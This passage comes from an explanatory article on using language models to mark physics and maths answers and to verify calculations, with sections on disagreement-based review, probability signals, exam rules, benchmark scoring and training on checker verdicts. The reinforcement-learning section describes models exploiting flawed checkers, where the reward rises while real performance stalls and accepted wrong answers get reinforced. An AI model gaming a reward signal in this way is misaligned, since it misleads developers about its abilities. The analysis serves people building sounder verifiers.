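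Calculation tools can also return wrong results. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) secretly replaced one result from a calculation tool with a plausible wrong one while two Claude models solved 31 maths problems. Accuracy fell from 100% to 72.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and to 81.5% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the software made the models review their work before submitting a final answer, both returned to 100%.

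Requiring a check worked much better than offering one. When the models could ask a fresh copy of themselves to review a result, they did so in only 7 of 54 cases, and their accuracy stayed near 80%. Accuracy recovered fully when review was compulsory, but this probably overstates how well the method works, because the problems were easy enough to solve without a tool. The tool was also wrong only once per problem, so a model that repeated the call got the right value. A program with a wrong constant would give the same wrong result every time.

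### Sending disagreements to a person

When several models mark the same answer, how much their marks differ may show whether a person should check it. Yeadon and colleagues tested this with their five models' blind marks. They ranked the school and textbook answers by how much the marks differed, then calculated what would happen if a person marked the most disputed ones correctly.

The most disputed 20% of the answers accounted for 59% of the error in the averaged marks. The fractional error was 0.127 across all the answers and 0.065 on the remaining 80%, which the models would still mark. Reviewing 5% of the answers would deal with 19% of the error.

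These figures are impressive, but some of the effect comes from averaging the marks. Suppose that three of the five models give the mark on a one-mark question and two don't. The average is 0.6, which is off by 0.4 if the correct mark is 1 and by 0.6 if it is 0. Disagreement therefore guarantees an error even when most of the models are right. A majority vote would award the mark, which could be correct. Repeating the analysis with majority votes would show how well disagreement identifies answers that the models as a group get wrong.

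This filter misses unanimous mistakes. The 22 answers that all five models completely misjudged (13 over-credited and nine under-credited) show no disagreement, so a person would review them last. They make up about 15% of the total error before any review, and more than a third of what remains after a person has dealt with the most disputed 20%.

Random checks could supplement the filter, but they would find few of these mistakes. About 920 answers would remain after the review, so a random sample of 100 would contain only two or three of the 22. Those would be enough to warn a department that its models miss the same mistakes, but most of the wrong marks would stay uncorrected.

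The filter also depends on the type of question. Yeadon and colleagues measured the correlation between disagreement and error for each kind of work:

| Work | Correlation between disagreement and error |
|---|---|
| School and textbook questions | 0.85 |
| University exam questions | 0.40 |
| Plots produced by code | 0.13 |
| Essays | −0.28 |

When a question has one right answer, two models that give different marks cannot both be right. But on a long exam question, the models may all give 2 marks out of 5 where the examiner gives 3. The exams also had only one human marker, whose inconsistency would weaken the correlation. Choosing answers by disagreement worked no better than choosing at random for plots, and worse for essays.

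### Trying the solution on related problems

A correct solution usually contains a method that works elsewhere. Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, used this to judge solutions to research-level maths problems. They showed a model the problem and one candidate solution, then asked it to solve a related problem with a known answer. The candidate's score is the share of attempts at the related problems that succeed:

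U = correct attempts / (m × T)

Here m is the number of related problems and T is the number of attempts at each. Suppose m = 2 and T = 8, so the model makes 16 attempts after reading each solution. If it gets 12 right after reading solution A and 5 right after reading solution B, the scores are 0.75 and 0.31, and A is more likely to be correct.

The table shows how often the top-ranked solution was correct, compared with an ordinary judge that used the same model and number of attempts. GPT-OSS-120B judged the first set and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B judged the others.

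| Problems | Ordinary judge | Related-problem score |
|---|---|---|
| Research-level, with related problems by experts | 67.2% | 76.3% |
| From maths papers, with related problems from earlier papers | 42.8% | 79.2% |
| From maths papers, with related problems by Gemini 3 Pro | 45.0% | 72.1% |
| Contest problems | 93.5% | 85.6% |

The method did worse on contest problems because they are easier. A model that can solve the related problem by itself will succeed whether or not the solution it read is correct. If the related problem is too hard, the model will fail either way. The results in the two middle rows are less certain than those in the first because models, not experts, labelled the solutions as right or wrong.

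Son and colleagues also examined 112 wrong solutions that the ordinary judge scored above average but their method scored below average. Of these, 80 skipped steps that a reader would need, and 35 relied on a named result without deriving it. Such solutions can look authoritative but don't help anyone solve another problem.

This method could catch some mistakes that running code cannot. For example, a related question might ask for the total force on the bottom of an aquarium and have a known answer that includes air pressure. A model that copies the method from GPT-3.5's pool solution will leave out air pressure and get the aquarium question wrong. The known answer thus provides outside information about whether air pressure should be included.

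It would probably miss simple slips, though. A solution that includes the air but gets the final multiplication wrong still teaches the right method, so it would score well, whereas a bare number contains no method to copy. Running the calculation as a program would catch the multiplication error.

A department with no solutions to its own exam could use published textbook questions as the related problems. Nobody seems to have tried this in physics, and many exam questions may be too easy for it to work with current models. Good related problems can also be expensive. Son and colleagues paid about $600 for each research-level problem with its variants and solutions.

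### Reading the probabilities behind the mark

Before a model writes a mark, it assigns a probability to each mark it could give. Girrbach and colleagues, who found that models tend to rate most responses highly, tried to recover finer distinctions from these internal signals. They tested three methods:

- *Weighted rating.* They multiplied each possible rating by its probability and added the results.
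- *Probability of "yes".* They asked whether the response was good and used the probability that the model would answer "yes".
- *Probe.* They trained a small program to predict the quality of a response from the model's internal activity.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10% to ratings of 7, 8 and 9 for one response. For another, it assigns 10%, 70% and 20% to ratings of 6, 7 and 8. The most likely rating is 7 for both responses, but the weighted ratings are 7.6 and 7.1.

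These internal signals are also the same every time for the same input, unlike written ratings. When Girrbach and colleagues asked for the same rating ten times, even the most consistent models gave their most common rating only 70% to 80% of the time.

Weighted ratings raised Phi-4's accuracy in choosing the better of two responses from 74% to 80%, averaged over ten benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B improved from 76% to 80%. But Qwen3 14B's weighted ratings were less accurate than its ordinary ones (64% against 74%), while a probe on the same model reached 78%. The best signal therefore varies between models, and identifying it requires labelled examples.

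These benchmarks measure the general quality of responses, not how well the signals detect wrong numbers. Sun and colleagues' probes could usually detect whether a model's own sums were right, which is some reason for optimism. But an internal signal can only reflect the model's own uncertainty. If a model interprets the total force as excluding the air, it may be just as confident in 4,198,320 N as in a correct answer.

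The probabilities could still help when all the models agree. Five models that each assign the mark a probability of 55% provide much weaker evidence than five that assign it 99%. If the Durham models accepted the 13 wrong answers without calculating, their probabilities might have been lower than usual, and a person could have reviewed those answers. If the models instead shared GPT-3.5's assumption, their probabilities would probably have been high. Testing this requires the probabilities, which some companies do not provide.

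### Marking exams

The rules limit how far an exam board can use these methods. Ofqual does not allow AI to be the only marker, and Yeadon and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act classes systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. High-risk systems of this kind are allowed, but they must meet obligations that include human oversight.

Reviewing only the most disputed 20% of answers would leave models as the only markers of the other 80%. This seems to conflict with Ofqual's position for the qualifications it regulates, such as GCSEs and A-levels. A board could instead have people mark every answer and use models to find marks that need a second look. This saves less work, but a model's mistake can't set a mark by itself. It can only cause an unnecessary review or fail to prompt a needed one.

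Ofqual does not regulate university degrees, so universities have more freedom. Yeadon and colleagues recommend using models for questions with few marks and clear criteria, and keeping people in charge of longer or more important work. They also advise departments to check first whether their human markers agree, since a model's marks can't be validated against unreliable human marks.

### Scoring benchmarks

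A benchmark's developers can usually avoid blind checking. If a question has a single numerical answer, they can store the value, its unit and a tolerance, and have a program compare each response with them. The program applies the same standard to every answer, however tidy the notation.

Language models are useful when a program can't recognize an equivalent answer, but they also make mistakes. *SCI-Verifier* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on scientific answers in many equivalent forms, chosen because models had disagreed about them. Even when given the reference answer, GPT-5 judged only 74.6% of the physics answers correctly, its lowest score in any subject.

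One sensible arrangement is to have a program check answers first and a model review only the answers that the program rejects, as in *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026). This helps because such programs often reject correct answers. The model can reverse those errors, but it can also accept wrong answers, so the developers should check a sample of its reversals.

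Multiple-choice questions are easy to score but exaggerate how well models calculate. Ran and colleagues gave models the same problems with and without four answer options. After correcting for guessing, accuracy was 12 to 39 points higher with the options. Sometimes a model calculated a badly wrong value, found that it wasn't listed and picked the nearest option, which happened to be right.

A fixed answer key also needs checking. Ran and colleagues found defects in 19 of the 67 question templates in that earlier benchmark. For their own benchmark, they stored each reference solution as a program that anyone can rerun. Models from three developers had to reach the same result independently, without seeing the expected answer, and people then checked it. The programs also let them change the numbers in a question and calculate the new answer automatically, which produced 1,730 extra versions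 on which memorizing the original answer doesn't help.

### Training on a checker's verdicts

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses a formula to explain why accepting wrong answers harms reinforcement learning. If the reward R is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, training maximizes the average of R. This average is the fraction of answers the checker accepts, so an accepted wrong answer earns the same reward as an accepted correct one.

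Suppose a model attempts the swimming-pool question ten times. Two answers are correct, five leave out the air, and three contain other mistakes. If the checker also leaves out the air but still accepts the correct answers, seven of the ten attempts earn the reward. The model can raise this to ten by always using the correct method or by always leaving out the air. The reward doesn't favour either method, but the wrong one has an advantage because it is already more common.

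Under-crediting, where a model gets no reward for a correct answer, slows learning but doesn't push the model towards a particular mistake. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) therefore treats a checker's silent acceptance of a wrong answer as the more dangerous error.

The measured effects vary widely. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) and *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) bring together results from several training experiments, most of them in maths or programming:

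| Mistakes by the checker | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Up to 20% of verdicts wrong | Within one point of training with correct verdicts |
| Verdicts reversed on up to 40% of questions | Slower or slightly weaker learning, but one model collapsed at 30% |
| Verdicts reversed on half of the questions | No learning |
| The model's own wrong answers used as the key to every question | 9 points lower on a set of maths problems |
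| Weak tests that let faulty programs pass | Reward up by about 8 points, with almost no change on new problems |

Youden's J helps explain the second and third rows. If a checker reverses a share e of its verdicts at random, J is 1 − 2e. When e is 40%, J is 0.2, so correct answers still earn more reward on average than wrong ones. At 50%, J is 0, and the verdicts contain no information. *Wrong the Same Way* cites a finding that random mistakes mainly slow training as long as J stays positive.

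Systematic mistakes can be worse than random ones. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which a small language model served as the checker during training, and the reward kept rising while true performance stalled. A rising reward is therefore poor evidence that a model is improving, so developers need to test the model on a separate set of problems with reliable answers.

Whether the same wrong answer works on many questions also matters. *Wrong the Same Way* tested this with 64 questions and a checker that accepted exactly one wrong answer to each. The number of questions that shared a wrong answer varied, while the rate of over-crediting stayed the same. Sharing could suppress or amplify the model's use of the wrong answers, so the rate alone does not predict the harm. The paper recommends checking whether the accepted wrong answers are ones the model already tends to give.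 A physics checker that overlooks a common omission would accept such answers.

A better checker can improve the model trained with it. Feng and colleagues trained a small model on maths using rewards from CoSineVerifier, and the model did better on two sets of competition problems than when the rewards came from other checkers.

### Second checks of professional calculations

A second check is useful to the extent that it catches errors the first one misses. Suppose a physicist and a model each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, 1% of errors get past both. If the model misses 60% of the errors the physicist misses, 6% get past both, even though the model still misses only 10% of errors overall.

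Using a different method makes it less likely that both checks contain the same mistake. The student in the wire example went wrong when converting the area to square metres. An engineer can avoid that conversion by working in newtons and millimetres. The load per unit area is 120 N/mm², and the stiffness is 2.0 × 10⁵ N/mm². Dividing the first by the second gives the stretch as a fraction of the wire's length:

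120 / (2.0 × 10⁵) = 6.0 × 10⁻⁴
6.0 × 10⁻⁴ × 2,000 mm = 1.2 mm

Without a reference solution, it helps to have the model calculate its own result before it sees the student's worksheet, and to compute the same quantity with a program written by someone else. Following the worksheet line by line is a much less independent check.

Independent data matter because no calculation can detect a wrong input that looks reasonable. Suppose the wire's cross-section is 1.5 mm², but someone wrote 1.0 mm² on the worksheet. The true stretch is 0.8 mm, but both methods give 1.2 mm, and so will any number of models that read the same worksheet. Finding this error requires checking the wire or its original specification. A model that receives only a colleague's worksheet can therefore supply at most the independent algorithm that TG-114 recommends for radiotherapy, not the independent data.
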